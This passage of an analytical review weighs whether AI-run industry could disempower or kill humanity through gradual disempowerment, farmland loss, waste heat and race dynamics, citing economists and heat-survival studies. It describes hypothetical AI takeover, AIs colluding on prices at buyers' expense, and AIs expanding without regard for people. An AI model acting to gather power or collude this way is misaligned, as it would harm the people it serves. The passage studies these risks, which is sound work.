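3. In more and more places, robots gain the same legal rights as humans. AI systems advise politicians, and later run for office themselves.
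4. In 2030, robots join the workforce as legal persons. They pledge to give their earnings to charity and pay small dividends to their creators. They soon do almost all paid work and become the world's main buyers as well as its main producers, while humans become a minority of voters.
5. Covering farmland with solar panels and other machine infrastructure becomes more profitable than growing food. In some regions, pollution that harms people but not machines also rises.
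6. People protest, but they have little money and few votes. Within a few years of the world giving up agriculture, most of the remaining humans starve or die of other side effects.

Critch and Tsimerman present this as a possibility to avoid, not a forecast. Their timetable is very fast, especially for legal changes, but their argument depends more on the order of events than on the dates.

The machines deliberately kill violent protesters "as pests", but most people die only because nobody grows food for them. The scenario stops short of extinction, because a few survivors could presumably grow their own food somewhere.

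In this scenario, machines end up with nearly all power because people gave them jobs, property and votes, not because any AI seized it. Nobody has to plot anything, so catching and stopping a plotting AI would not help.

### Who could afford farmland

In many places, a solar farm already earns more per hectare than a wheat field. Farmers still grow wheat because demand for electricity is limited and because food shortages raise prices until farming is profitable again. But shortages raise food prices only if hungry people have money to spend. If machines did most of the buying and their demand for electricity kept growing, landowners could earn more by leasing their fields to them than by farming.

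Economists had already worked out much of the reasoning behind this view. In *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment*, Korinek and Stiglitz (2018) wrote of a "Malthusian destiny" that superhuman machines might bring about. Thomas Malthus feared that the human population would outgrow its food supply, but in this version the machine population grows until land and energy run short. Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* expects the same two resources to limit growth in the long run, since investment cannot create more of them, and considers it highly plausible that wages would then fall below what a person needs to live. In the Darden School of Business' *The Rise of Artificially Intelligent Agents*, Korinek describes a possible economy "of the machines, by the machines and for the machines".

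People could grow richer and still lose their farmland. Suppose the world economy grew a thousandfold while the human share of it fell to 1 percent. People would be ten times richer and could buy far more of whatever machines make. But the amount of farmland would not grow, and the machines would have 99 times as much money as people to bid for it.

People might still outbid machines for enough land, because they would spend a much larger share of their income on food than machines would spend on fields. Land also might not become so expensive. *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition* (2026) models an economy in which automated production becomes extremely cheap while land stays scarce. Rents in the model can rise enormously but don't have to, because their direction depends on real spending in the automated sector and not only on how cheap its products become.

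Governments could also tax landowners. Korinek and Stiglitz, in a passage quoted in *Korinek & Stiglitz — AI, Innovator Rents and Non-Distortionary Redistribution*, note that taxing something in fixed supply does not discourage anyone from producing it. A government could therefore pay to feed people by taxing the same high rents that were pricing them out.

### The production web

Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021) had already described a similar process. Companies adopt software that does their managers' jobs, and companies without it fall behind. The automated companies trade more and more with each other in materials, construction and power, until they form a "production web" that can run without outside input.

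For a long time this looks like good news, because people get plenty of cheap goods, which also makes it hard to prove in court that the companies are doing any harm. Countries with loose rules boom, and stricter countries either relax their rules or lose influence. By the time people realise that the companies' goals don't include human survival, people depend on the companies for their basic needs and could shut them down only through civil war. The companies then gradually use up or destroy things that people need and machines don't, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

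Critch tells several versions of this story. Managers are replaced first in one and engineers first in another, but the outcome is the same in each. He compares the process to a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others carry on, and it makes little difference who is in front. He concludes that making one AI system safe, or shutting down one company, might not change where the whole economy is heading.

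Jan Kulveit and colleagues made a broader version of the argument in 2025, which they called "gradual disempowerment". *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) summarises it as a process in which AI systems replace people in the economy, culture and government, and institutions slowly stop serving human interests. Governments and companies have so far had to keep people alive and fairly healthy because they needed workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If machines filled those roles, that reason would disappear, and people would survive only if they had enough power of their own or if someone with power still wanted them to survive.

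### Private gains and shared heat

Competition can ruin the planet even when every competitor wants to avoid this. Suppose twenty AI companies can each build a power station that is worth 10 to its owner, but whose heat does 100 in damage, spread equally among all twenty. Each owner gains 10 and suffers only 5 from its own station's heat, so it is better off building whatever the others do. If all twenty build, each gains 10 and suffers 100 in damage. This is a commons problem, in which each actor keeps the gain from using a shared resource but bears only part of the harm.

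The example assumes that the companies suffer from the heat, or care about people who do. If neither is true, they have no reason to reach an agreement. People would then die because the companies were indifferent to them, and competition would only make it happen sooner.

Overheating the planet would also take fewer countries than starving everyone. One large economy that kept growing could do it, while everyone would starve only if almost every country gave up farming. A country that kept its fields could feed its own people even if every other country covered its land with solar panels, as long as nobody conquered it, but it could not keep out the heat. The commons problem is therefore a stronger argument for death by heat than for the starvation that Critch and Tsimerman describe.

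### How much restraint costs in a race

Small differences in growth add up quickly. Suppose an economy that holds back for people's sake grows at a continuous rate of 0.7 a year, while its rival grows at 0.8. The first roughly doubles every year and the second grows about 2.2-fold. If they start out equal, then after ten years:

restrained economy ÷ rival = e^(0.7 × 10) ÷ e^(0.8 × 10) = e⁻¹ ≈ 0.37

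The restrained economy is about a thousand times larger than when it started, but only 37 percent of its rival's size.

A pause can set an economy back even further. If industry doubles every ten days, an economy that pauses for a month misses three doublings and ends up one-eighth the size of a rival that kept going. It stays at one-eighth if both then grow at the same rate. If industry doubled once a year, the same pause would leave it only about 6 percent smaller. Greenblatt's tiny estimate of the loss from a month's delay applies to an AI with no rivals. In a race, an AI that delayed for a month could lose seven-eighths of its relative size, and perhaps its ability to defend itself.

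Both examples assume that sparing people slows growth a great deal. In the first, it cuts the growth rate by an eighth. By the time the rival had grown 6,400-fold, enough to raise today's energy use to the level of all the sunlight Earth absorbs, the restrained economy would be about two-thirds smaller than the rival. If sparing people cut the growth rate by only 1 percent, the restrained economy would be only about 8 percent smaller at that point.

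Growing food for eight billion people would probably take far less than 1 percent of such a large economy's output. Keeping the planet cool would require almost no sacrifice until industry approached the limit of safe heating. After that, an economy that respected the limit would have to stop growing on Earth while its rivals continued. Unless economies could grow in space instead, the pressure to exceed the limit would be greatest just when doing so became deadly.

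### Owners, voters and their food

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a critique of Kulveit and colleagues, questions whether humans would lose their money. People would stop earning wages, but profits from automated factories would still go to the owners, who would be human unless the law let AIs own property. If AIs did earn wages, governments could tax them at more than 50 percent and give the money to people. Competition doesn't obviously require AIs to own anything, since people can compete just as hard by telling their AIs to make as much money as possible for them.

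The critique accepts that wealth and power could end up with very few people. That would be terrible for everyone else, but humans would go extinct only if those few died too. Only a few dozen people lead the main AI companies and the governments of the United States and China, and they would have a strong interest in surviving. If their AIs were truthful, these leaders would get plenty of warning. At worst, they could shelter in a bunker until the race was over.

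*Capital ownership will not prevent human disempowerment* replies that owners have lost control before. European aristocrats entered the Industrial Revolution with most of the land and political power, yet within 100 to 200 years they had become minor players, because much of the growth went to new kinds of business that they did not own or understand. The essay argues that human owners would likewise fail to capture all of the growth in an AI economy, and that AIs would build up wealth from the rest. If the original owners kept 99 percent of new wealth in each round of growth, their share would take about 69 rounds to fall by half. If they kept only half, their share would fall below 1 percent in seven rounds.

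A reader of that essay answered that the heirs of the nobility are still very rich on average, although others pointed out that many noble families lost everything through revolution or conquest. Another reader made the better objection that aristocrats had to rely on managers and workers with interests of their own, whereas AIs that truly served their owners would spend all their effort on making those owners richer. The historical comparison is therefore weak if AIs do what their owners want. It also concerns relative power more than survival. According to the essay, people might live far better than they do now while their share of the economy shrinks toward zero, and their long-term survival depends on how fiercely AIs compete and how much they need the same resources as people.

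In reply to the critique, Kulveit argued that ownership and taxes both depend on a state to enforce them, so people would rely on the state more than ever. He also argued that people can own something in name and have no say in it. British customs officers, for example, have collected money in the monarch's name since about the thirteenth century, but the monarch no longer decides how to spend it. One reader objected that English kings did not lose power slowly and peacefully. Charles I was executed, and later kings gave way partly because they remembered his execution. By that comparison, people would notice they were losing power and fight, which would make it more like an ordinary takeover.

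Voting might also protect people. *How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes legal entities called "A-corps" through which AIs could build up resources. It responds to the worry about disempowerment by noting that humans will still vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. This protection works only while humans are most of the voters, and in Critch and Tsimerman's scenario, robots get the vote and soon outnumber humans.

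Even if only humans voted, governments might stop responding to voters. *Position* (2026), a paper in favour of taxing AI use, compares a government funded by AI companies to oil states such as Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman, which need their citizens' work less and so have less reason to look after them. It claims that most people in such states live in abject poverty, but this is not true of Saudi Arabia or Oman, where oil money pays for extensive public services. These two countries are better evidence that a government can deny people political power and still provide for them.

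Jedlička objects more generally that hardly anyone in stories of gradual decline fights back effectively. Kulveit and colleagues describe many ways the loss of control could reinforce itself, but none in which public alarm slows it down. In Critch and Tsimerman's scenario, people resist only once they have no power left. Real people would probably react when food prices first soared, while they still had votes and perhaps armies. Their resistance could cause other disasters, but it makes a quiet slide into starvation less likely.

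### Whether rivals could agree to stop

AIs might be better than governments at making binding agreements. They could negotiate quickly, and perhaps let each other inspect their code to prove that they would keep their word. But their agreements would protect people only if some of the AIs had that goal. There is some evidence that AIs can coordinate even without meaning to. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) describes experiments in which independent AI agents set prices in a repeated game and kept them above the competitive level, which benefited the sellers at the buyers' expense. In one version of Critch's production web, three networks of self-building factories avoid war by dividing the Earth between them, and each then fills its own sector with factories.

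*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* describes an inspection problem that could keep countries from trusting each other's AIs. To check that a foreign AI would keep a promise, your AI would need to see all its code and training data. The foreign country would refuse, because it would have no proof that your AI wouldn't pass its secrets on to you.

A cap on heat would be easier to check than a promise about motives, because satellites can measure the infrared radiation from factories. AIs might want a cap for selfish reasons, since overheating can damage machines and makes them harder to cool. But electronics can run at temperatures that would kill a person, so AIs that cared only about their machines might set the cap too high for humans to survive.

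The Montreal Protocol of 1987 addressed a similar problem by committing countries to phase out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. Every country eventually joined, and the world has phased out about 99 percent of those chemicals. Only a few companies made them, substitutes were available, and the treaty restricted trade with countries that stayed outside. Emissions of one banned chemical began to rise again after 2012. Scientists detected the increase in air samples and traced much of it to eastern China, and emissions then fell.

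The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 was much less successful. It limited greenhouse gas emissions only in richer countries. The United States never ratified it, and Canada, whose emissions were far above its limit, announced in 2011 that it would leave. Most of the countries that stayed met their targets, but the world's carbon dioxide emissions still rose by about half between 1990 and 2012.

A cap on industrial heat would share Montreal's advantages if only a few AI-run economies had to agree and each could see what the others were doing. But it would also share Kyoto's main weakness, because almost everything an economy does uses energy. It would be even harder to meet than Kyoto's limits in one respect, because switching to low-carbon energy cuts emissions, but nearly all energy use still ends up as heat. Rapid growth could make matters worse. It took years to notice the banned chemical and stop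 it. If industry doubled every ten days, an economy that cheated unnoticed for a month would be eight times the size of those that had kept to the cap.

### Evidence that would settle the matter

Neither Critch's scenarios nor the replies to them estimate how much growth an AI economy would give up by keeping Earth habitable, which is the most useful number missing from the debate. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* asks for this kind of detail, such as a concrete case where someone would have a strong incentive to stop producing food. If keeping Earth habitable lowered the growth rate by only 1 percent, competition would be a poor explanation for human extinction, but if it lowered the rate by an eighth, even AIs that wanted people to live might not risk growing more slowly than their competitors.

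Other evidence should appear as AI spreads through the economy. It would be worrying if courts and parliaments let AIs own land or vote, or if a growing share of income went to companies with no human owners. Rising food prices would matter most if solar farms and data centres were outbidding farmers for land, pushing prices up faster than the poorest people's incomes rose.

Researchers could also adapt the pricing experiments to test AI agents directly. The agents would run competing industries whose pollution harmed only a group of bystanders, and each agent would have a slight preference for keeping the bystanders alive. Researchers could then see whether the agents agreed on a limit and kept to it as growth got faster.

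## The view that industrial growth will stay too slow or too limited to threaten survival

Every argument so far about motives and competition depends on the assumption that machine industry could one day be thousands of times larger than it is now. Sceptics doubt that it will grow that much soon, or at all. Human energy use would have to double 12 or 13 times to match the sunlight Earth absorbs, and each doubling requires more mines, power stations and chip factories that someone has to plan, pay for and build. If each doubling takes decades, people will have centuries to notice the heat and respond. And until machines can run their whole supply chain, an AI would still depend on people to keep it running, so it would destroy itself by ruining the planet.

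### Capable AI in a slow-moving society

People can doubt that industry will grow quickly and still expect rapid progress in AI. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but think that human and organizational change will set the pace at which AI transforms society. They give the example of medicine, where an AI might discover drugs much faster than people do, but clinical trials would still take years because of regulation and safety risks.

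Narayanan and Kapoor had made the original case a year earlier in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They compared AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world without acting as independent beings, and argued that in fields where mistakes are dangerous, adoption lags decades behind invention.

Economic evidence so far fits this view. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper by Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), found that most American firms use AI lightly or not at all, and that its effect on national productivity still appears small. Investment in data centres has surged, but so have the prices of some parts, such as memory chips, because suppliers can't keep up with demand.

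Kapoor and colleagues also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended ones. When they had AI agents attempt open-ended AI research, expert reviewers firmly rejected the resulting papers. Running a mine or building a power station involves unreliable suppliers and broken equipment, which makes it closer to open-ended work than to a mathematics problem.

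They are writing about society in general, not extinction, and the bottlenecks they describe would protect people less well in the scenarios that matter here. Many of these bottlenecks are human institutions. A planning law slows a company that obeys it, but not an AI that has taken over the government. They also ask how bottlenecks could be reduced, for example by making drug testing faster. If people remove bottlenecks for good reasons, the same reforms could let industry grow faster.

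### What economists expect

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* reports a survey of 69 economists, along with AI experts and skilled forecasters, that ended in February 2026. The median forecast was that the American economy would grow by 2.5 percent a year. The economists gave a 14 percent chance to a scenario of rapid progress, in which by 2030 AI outperforms people at most mental and physical tasks and robots can help in any factory in the world. Even in that scenario, their median growth forecast was 3.5 percent, with an 80 percent range of 1 to 7 percent for 2050.

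*The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) attributes the gap between high and low growth forecasts largely to whether forecasters expect AI that can match people at all tasks. However, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) found in their survey that experts disagreed mainly about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less about how soon it would arrive. Their evidence is better because they asked the same people both questions. Their finding also means that impressive new AI systems will not settle the argument about growth by themselves.

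Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, are two economists who describe themselves as extremely bullish on AI. They still consider growth above 10 percent a year extremely unlikely within 10 to 15 years, and think 4 to 5 percent is a more reasonable baseline. They have bet money that American growth per person will stay below 15 percent in every year through 2033. They concede that standard theory allows explosive growth, but say it needs five things at once:

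- AI automates work quickly across the whole economy.
- People keep spending heavily on the things that AI makes, rather than on things that still need human work or scarce materials.
- Somebody can afford to buy the output, and firms invest to produce it.
- AI-driven cyberattacks do not destroy much of the value.
- AI automates research, so that technology also improves explosively.

The reason partial automation might achieve so little is easiest to see in the "weak links" model of Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*. In their model, production consists of many tasks and needs all of them. A number σ describes how easily more of one task can make up for less of another, and they set it below 1, which means not very easily. If σ is ½, their formula for total output Y from *n* tasks becomes:

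1/Y = 1/Y₁ + 1/Y₂ + … + 1/Yₙ

Suppose there are ten tasks and workers produce one unit of each, so that Y is 0.1. If machines then do five of the tasks in unlimited amounts, those five terms fall to zero and Y doubles to 0.2. If machines do nine, Y rises to 1. If all the displaced workers also moved to the tenth task, Y would reach 10, a hundred times its original value. That is fewer than seven doublings. If energy use grew in step with output, it would take about twice as many doublings to match the sunlight Earth absorbs. The limit disappears only when machines take over the last task.

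When Jones and Tonetti fitted a fuller version of the model to American data and assumed that AI continued past patterns of automation, growth reached only 2.5 percent by 2075. When they assumed that the whole economy automated as fast as the computer industry has, growth exploded, but not until around 2060. The reply *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), on the blog Bayesian Investor, accepts much of this but predicts that automation will come sooner and so lead to growth of at least 30 percent a year by 2040.

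Older forecasts were lower still. In 2024 Daron Acemoglu, whose estimate sceptics often cite, multiplied the share of the economy's tasks that AI could affect (20 percent) by the share of those worth automating (23 percent), the average saving (27 percent) and labour's share of the value (53.5 percent). This gave a productivity gain of 0.66 percent over ten years. The MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* shows that Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel got ten times as much from the same formula in the same year by choosing higher inputs.

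Acemoglu's estimate is now mainly of historical interest, because it was about the AI of its time and its formula suits only small changes. The formula does not account for factories that build more factories. Even if AI could do every task at no cost, the formula would give a gain of 53.5 percent, which is less than one doubling.

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) covers a wider range of outcomes than earlier work, with three scenarios for the years to 2030. In the modest scenario, AI adds less than half a percentage point to annual economic growth. In the extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's mental work by 2030, and growth rises to 15 percent a year.

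### How much time slow growth would buy

If the world's energy use grew as fast as these forecasts say the economy might, it would match the sunlight Earth absorbs after the following times:

| Growth per year | Where the rate comes from | Years to match absorbed sunlight |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | Median forecast in the survey | About 355 |
| 3.5% | Economists' median if AI progress is rapid | About 255 |
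| 4.5% | Middle of Moll and Imas's baseline | About 200 |
| 7% | Top of the economists' 80 percent range | About 130 |
| 15% | Extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues | About 63 |
| 30% | Bayesian Investor's minimum for 2040 | About 33 |

Dangerous heating would come some doublings earlier. But energy use usually grows more slowly than the economy, and most of these rates are for the United States alone.

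If their forecasts hold, the economists are right that extinction from waste heat is not close. But none of them forecasts that growth will stop, and Moll and Imas say they are not arguing about 2080 or 2100. Slow growth makes people safer mainly by giving them time to act.

A bigger problem is that these forecasts are about gross domestic product, which measures what an economy produces for people and firms to buy. Two of Moll and Imas's five conditions concern customers. An AI that owned mines and factories would not need customers. It would need to automate only the tasks that go into making more machines, so it would not be slowed down if nursing and hairdressing remained impossible to automate. Weak links in the wider economy are therefore good evidence about growth while people remain in charge, but much poorer evidence about growth after a takeover.

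Making machines also has weak links, though, and a shortage of transformers or memory chips would delay an AI just as it does a company. *A.I. and Our Economic Future (Jones, 2026)* adds that weak links may make some dangers arrive sooner, because someone who breaks one essential link can do great damage.

### The people an AI would depend on

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, gives a different reason why an AI would not kill everyone early on. Data centres need electricity, and people run the power stations and replace the parts that break. Advanced AI chips last about five to seven years, and making new ones requires one of the most complicated supply chains in the world. Each step relies on a few firms in different countries, and much of the knowledge is in the heads of engineers who learned it on the job. An AI that killed these people would have only a few years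 before its own hardware wore out.

The argument is about an AI that kills people on purpose, but it applies equally to one that overheats the planet or poisons the air. Such an AI would have a selfish reason to keep Earth habitable, even if it didn't care about people.

AI Impacts argues that a superintelligence could not be sure of learning to do all this work itself without practice, since even people with perfectly good hands take years to learn a skilled trade. Practice would also expose the AI, because a machine-run chip factory is easier to spot than a hidden motive. The AI might instead persuade the necessary workers to help it, but it would have to win over a great many people across the world.

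One reader complained that the argument overlooks obvious ways around these obstacles, such as an AI stockpiling chips or using simpler ones that are easier to produce. Practice at making chips would not necessarily alarm anyone either, since chip companies would be glad to automate their factories and their customers would probably welcome it.

The argument shows that industry would depend on people until machines can mine, manufacture, repair and generate power on their own, but it gives no reason to expect people to be safe after that. Eight billion people could not staff an industry thousands of times larger than today's unless machines did nearly all the work, so this dependence would almost certainly be over by the time industry was large enough for its waste heat to overheat the planet.

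An AI's dependence on human workers is a better safeguard against dangers that could arise while industry is still small, such as the AI polluting the air around the cities whose workers it needs. Even then, dependence deters only an AI that understands the consequences of its actions and can control them. It would not prevent an accident with self-replicating machines, and rival AIs might each damage a workforce that they all relied on.

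### AIs with no wish to expand

Most AIs may not seek to expand. AI Impacts doubts that advanced AIs will necessarily have long-term goals, and says that those without them would be under less pressure to gather resources. In *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI* (Gans, 2026), Acemoglu grants that current models have impressive capabilities but objects to equating intelligence with goal-driven, autonomous behaviour. Plants and insects pursue goals largely by themselves, yet people don't call them intelligent for it. If intelligence and the pursuit of goals are separate in this way, a highly intelligent AI might have no goals.

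Yudkowsky replies that companies will keep building AIs until one of the AIs does want to expand. If each of 100 AIs independently had a 1 percent chance of wanting unlimited growth, there would be a 63 percent chance that at least one did. But AIs trained in similar ways would probably share motives, so the chances would not be independent.

One expanding AI is enough to threaten survival only if the others let it continue. If it started with a thousandth of the world's industry and doubled its machines every year while everyone else stood still, it would take about ten years to match all the others combined, and for most of that time they could easily stop it. If it doubled every ten days, they would have about 100 days. The argument that one expanding AI is enough is therefore much stronger if growth is fast, but sceptics deny that it will be.

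An AI without ambitions might also carry out the ambitions of its owners. If they ordered it to build as many power stations as possible, it could heat the planet without having any desires of its own.

### Robots, building times and factories without people

Robot production is one of the easiest indicators to track. According to the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*, the number of industrial robots in operation rose by 9 percent in 2025 to 5 million. Factories installed more than 600,000 new robots that year, 11 percent more than the year before, and the federation forecasts 655,000 installations in 2026 and 806,000 in 2029. At 9 percent a year, the stock would double about every eight years, so 12 or 13 doublings would take around a century.

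China installed 354,000 industrial robots in 2025, 59 percent of the world total. Xinhua's *China remains world's largest industrial robot market* (2026) reports that installations in the country's metal and machinery industry, the sector closest to machines making machines, rose by 44 percent to 78,700. But the International Federation of Robotics expects the Chinese market as a whole to grow by only 5 to 10 percent a year through 2029.

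The number of humanoid robots is growing much faster, from a tiny base. The market analysts Counterpoint Research counted more than 38,000 shipped in the first nine months of 2026, over 16,000 of them in the third quarter, according to DIGITIMES's *全球人形機器人3Q26出貨量突破1.6萬台 中國雙雄穩居市佔領頭羊* (2026). These counts are rough. Counterpoint put first-half shipments at 22,000, nearly four times as many as a year earlier, but ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) cites another firm's count of 19,100 and a Chinese industry alliance's claim of more than 30,000 from Chinese makers alone.

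Few of these humanoids work in manufacturing. In the first half of 2026, more than 60 percent went to entertainment, education, research and data collection, according to Counterpoint figures reported in 杨's *Counterpoint：2026 年上半年全球人形机器人出货量同比增长近 300%，商用落地持续提速* (2026). Manufacturing took 13 percent, or about 2,900 robots, roughly 1 percent of the number of industrial robots that factories install in six months. Still, if shipments kept quadrupling every year from about 50,000, they would pass 5 million a year in less than four years. Several more years of such growth, with most of the robots going into factories and mines, would be strong evidence against the sceptics' view.

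Construction times matter just as much, because robots cannot multiply faster than the factories that build them and the power stations that run them. Some of the surveyed economists said their forecasts were modest partly because power plants, data centres and robot factories take many years to build. Construction times vary widely, though. A new reactor at the Vogtle nuclear plant in Georgia took about ten years, while Tesla built its Shanghai car factory and began delivering cars from it within a year. The sceptical view would look weaker if chip factories and power stations were regularly built as fast as that car factory.

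The most direct test of whether industry still depends on people is how much factory work happens without them. Robot counts are a poor guide, because a factory may run all night with nobody inside and still need people to supply its parts, repair its machines and mine its metals. A better measure would be the human hours that go into one new robot along its whole supply chain. If that number fell close to zero, robot production could grow without being limited by the supply of human workers.

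## How much environmental change would kill most or all humans

How much time slow growth would give people depends on how much heat, darkness or bad air they can survive. These limits are the same whether the cause is a factory, an asteroid or a war, so most of the evidence comes from medicine, climate science and research on nuclear war.

### The limit for humid heat

A resting person produces about 100 watts of heat and has to get rid of it. In hot weather the body relies mainly on sweat, which carries heat away as it evaporates. Sweat evaporates quickly in dry air and slowly in humid air, so air temperature alone is a poor guide to danger. Researchers often use the wet-bulb temperature, the reading on a thermometer wrapped in wet cloth with air blowing over it. This is the lowest temperature to which evaporating water can cool a surface in that air. At 100 percent humidity it equals the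 air temperature, and in drier air it is lower.

Sherwood and Huber (2010), in *An adaptability limit to climate change due to heat stress*, argued that people cannot survive long above a wet-bulb temperature of 35°C. The body's core stays near 37°C, and the skin has to be at 35°C or below for heat to flow outward. Above the wet-bulb limit, even soaking wet skin in a strong wind can't stay that cool. The core then warms until the person dies, usually at 42 or 43°C. Sherwood and Huber estimated that no one could endure about six hours of this. They deliberately made the limit generous by assuming a person who is naked, resting in the shade and doused with water in a gale.

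Laboratory trials later found that people start to overheat at lower temperatures. Penn State's *Humans can't endure temperatures and humidities as high as previously thought* describes a trial in which 24 people aged 18 to 34 each swallowed a capsule that transmitted their core temperature. They then cycled lightly or walked slowly in a chamber while researchers gradually raised the heat or the humidity. Their core temperatures began to climb steadily at wet-bulb temperatures of 30 to 31°C in humid conditions and 25 to 28°C in hot, dry ones.

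Vecellio, Huber and Kenney (2024), in *Why not 35°C?*, explain the gap between theory and experiment. The volunteers wore clothes, they didn't sweat enough to keep all their skin wet, and their skin warmed to between 36 and 38.5°C. They also lived in temperate Pennsylvania and weren't used to such conditions, so people in hot countries might tolerate somewhat more heat.

These trials measured when the body starts to lose control of its temperature, which happens before death, though news reports often treat the results as a new, lower limit for survival. *Validating new limits for human thermoregulation* (Meade, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) tested how much later heat stroke would follow by keeping 12 volunteers in the heat for up to nine hours. At a wet-bulb temperature of about 33.7°C, the volunteers were on course for heat stroke within ten hours. At about 30.9°C, their body temperature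 rose so slowly that heat stroke would have taken more than a day. A cool night could therefore save someone at 30.9°C, but probably not at 33.7°C.

Vanos, Guzman-Echavarria and colleagues (2023), in *A physiological approach for assessing human survivability and liveability to heat*, modelled fatal heat exposure, which no trial can test. They calculated what conditions would raise a resting person's core temperature to 43°C within six hours in the shade. In fully humid air, the limit was a wet-bulb temperature of 34.3°C for young adults and 34.0°C for people over 65, close to the old theoretical limit. At 10 percent humidity, the wet-bulb limits were 25.8°C and 21.9°C, which correspond to air temperatures of 53°C and 46°C. The wet-bulb limits are lower in dry air because people can't sweat fast enough to use all the cooling it allows.

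Older people already face such conditions sometimes. A 2026 study of six heatwaves, including Phoenix in 2023 and Mecca in 2024, found that none came near a wet-bulb temperature of 35°C. Yet Mother Jones' *Nonsurvivable* (2026) reports that all six had periods that older people could not have survived without shade. In Phoenix and in Larkana, Pakistan, even shade would not have been enough. The heatwaves killed thousands, but most older residents of these cities survived, presumably because they could cool down. Heat beyond the limit kills people who stay in it, so the death toll depends heavily on whether people have electricity and water.

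### How many people would live beyond the limit

Euronews' *Deadly, humid heat could 'send a lot of people to emergency medical care'* (2023) reports researchers' projections based on the lower limit from the Penn State trials. At 2°C of warming above preindustrial levels, about 750 million people, roughly a tenth of today's population, would face a week of dangerous humid heat each year. At 3°C, over 1.5 billion people would, or roughly a fifth. At 4°C, humid heat in the Yemeni port of Hodeidah would exceed the limit on about 300 days a year.

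Extreme heat endangers older adults over a much larger area than younger adults. Columbia Climate School's *Huge Areas May Face Possibly Fatal Heat Waves if Warming Continues* (2025) describes an assessment of where such heat makes core body temperature rise uncontrollably. Between 1994 and 2023, this happened on about 2 percent of the world's land for adults under 60, and on more than 20 percent for older adults. With 4 to 5°C of warming, the figure for older adults would reach about 60 percent.

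Warming on this scale would be a disaster, but most people would survive the heat itself. Sherwood and Huber calculated that their 35°C wet-bulb limit would first be crossed in small areas after about 7°C of global warming, and where most people now live after 11 to 12°C. They found that peak wet-bulb temperatures rise by about 0.75°C for each degree of global warming. If a wet-bulb temperature of 33.7°C is deadly over a long day, as the trial by Meade and colleagues suggests, the heat would become deadly where most people now live after around 10°C of warming, nearly two degrees sooner.

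People could move to places that would stay cool enough for much longer. In a simulation roughly equivalent to 10°C of warming, even Siberia had peak wet-bulb temperatures above about 31°C, higher than any in today's tropics. Another five degrees or so of global warming would raise those peaks to 35°C. High mountains and Antarctica start out far colder, so the world might have to warm by 20 to 30°C before everywhere became unlivable without artificial cooling. That is a rough extrapolation, far outside the range in which climate models can be checked against weather records. But mammals survived around 50 million years ago, when the world was perhaps 10°C warmer than now.

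### Dimmer sunlight

The closest evidence on lost sunlight comes from studies of nuclear winter, in which soot from burning cities rises high into the atmosphere and blocks the Sun for years. *Extinction of the human species*, a review published in 2025, cites an estimate by Xia and colleagues that over 5 billion people could die after a war between Russia and the United States. Xia's team simulated the climate after six wars of different sizes, then used crop, pasture and fishery models to estimate how much food each country could produce in the second year, after people had eaten their stored food.

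| Soot (million tonnes) | Fall in sunlight on cropland | Fall in world food calories, year 2 | People without food by the end of year 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5–6% | 8% | 0.3 billion |
| 16 | About 15% | 24% | 0.9 billion |
| 27 | About 25% | 33% | 1.4 billion |
| 37 | About 30% | 42% | 2.1 billion |
| 47 | About 35% | 49% | 2.5 billion |
| 150 | 70–75% | 81% | 5.3 billion |

The simulations give the loss of sunlight in watts. Cropland normally receives roughly 175 to 190 W per square metre, averaged over day and night. It lost 10 W of this in the mildest case and 130 W in the worst. The four percentages in between are interpolated by assuming that each extra tonne of soot blocks a similar share of the remaining light. The calorie figures assume that farmers keep feeding their animals as usual. The last column assumes that people eat half of the grain normally fed to animals, that countries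 stop trading food, and that the world has its 2010 population of 6.7 billion.

In the mildest wars, at the top of the table, the loss of trade matters more than the loss of sunlight. If countries stopped trading food in a normal year, about 5 percent of people would go without food, which is more than in the mildest war. If people ate all the grain now fed to animals, wasted nothing and shared food equally across the world, there would be enough for everyone even with 47 million tonnes of soot in the air. In the worst case, crop production falls by about 90 percent in the third and fourth years, and no amount of sharing would feed everyone.

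According to the 2025 review, Reisner and colleagues predict that a nuclear war would produce and spread much less soot. This dispute is about how well cities burn and how high the smoke rises. It has little bearing on how crops respond to lost sunlight, which is what matters for industrial dimming.

However, soot is an imperfect stand-in for a permanent loss of sunlight, because it clears before the oceans have finished cooling. Cold does much of the damage to crops, with cropland up to 15°C colder in the worst case, so a much smaller loss of sunlight could be deadlier if it were permanent. In several climate models, a permanent drop of roughly a tenth eventually freezes the seas to the equator.

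The asteroid that hit Mexico 66 million years ago damaged the environment more than any war. Simulations suggest that dust and soot blocked enough sunlight to stop photosynthesis for up to two years. About three-quarters of species died out, including nearly all land animals heavier than a large dog. Some small mammals, birds and reptiles survived, probably by eating seeds, insects and dead matter. Humans are large and need a lot of food, but they can store it and light fires.

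### Air that people can't breathe

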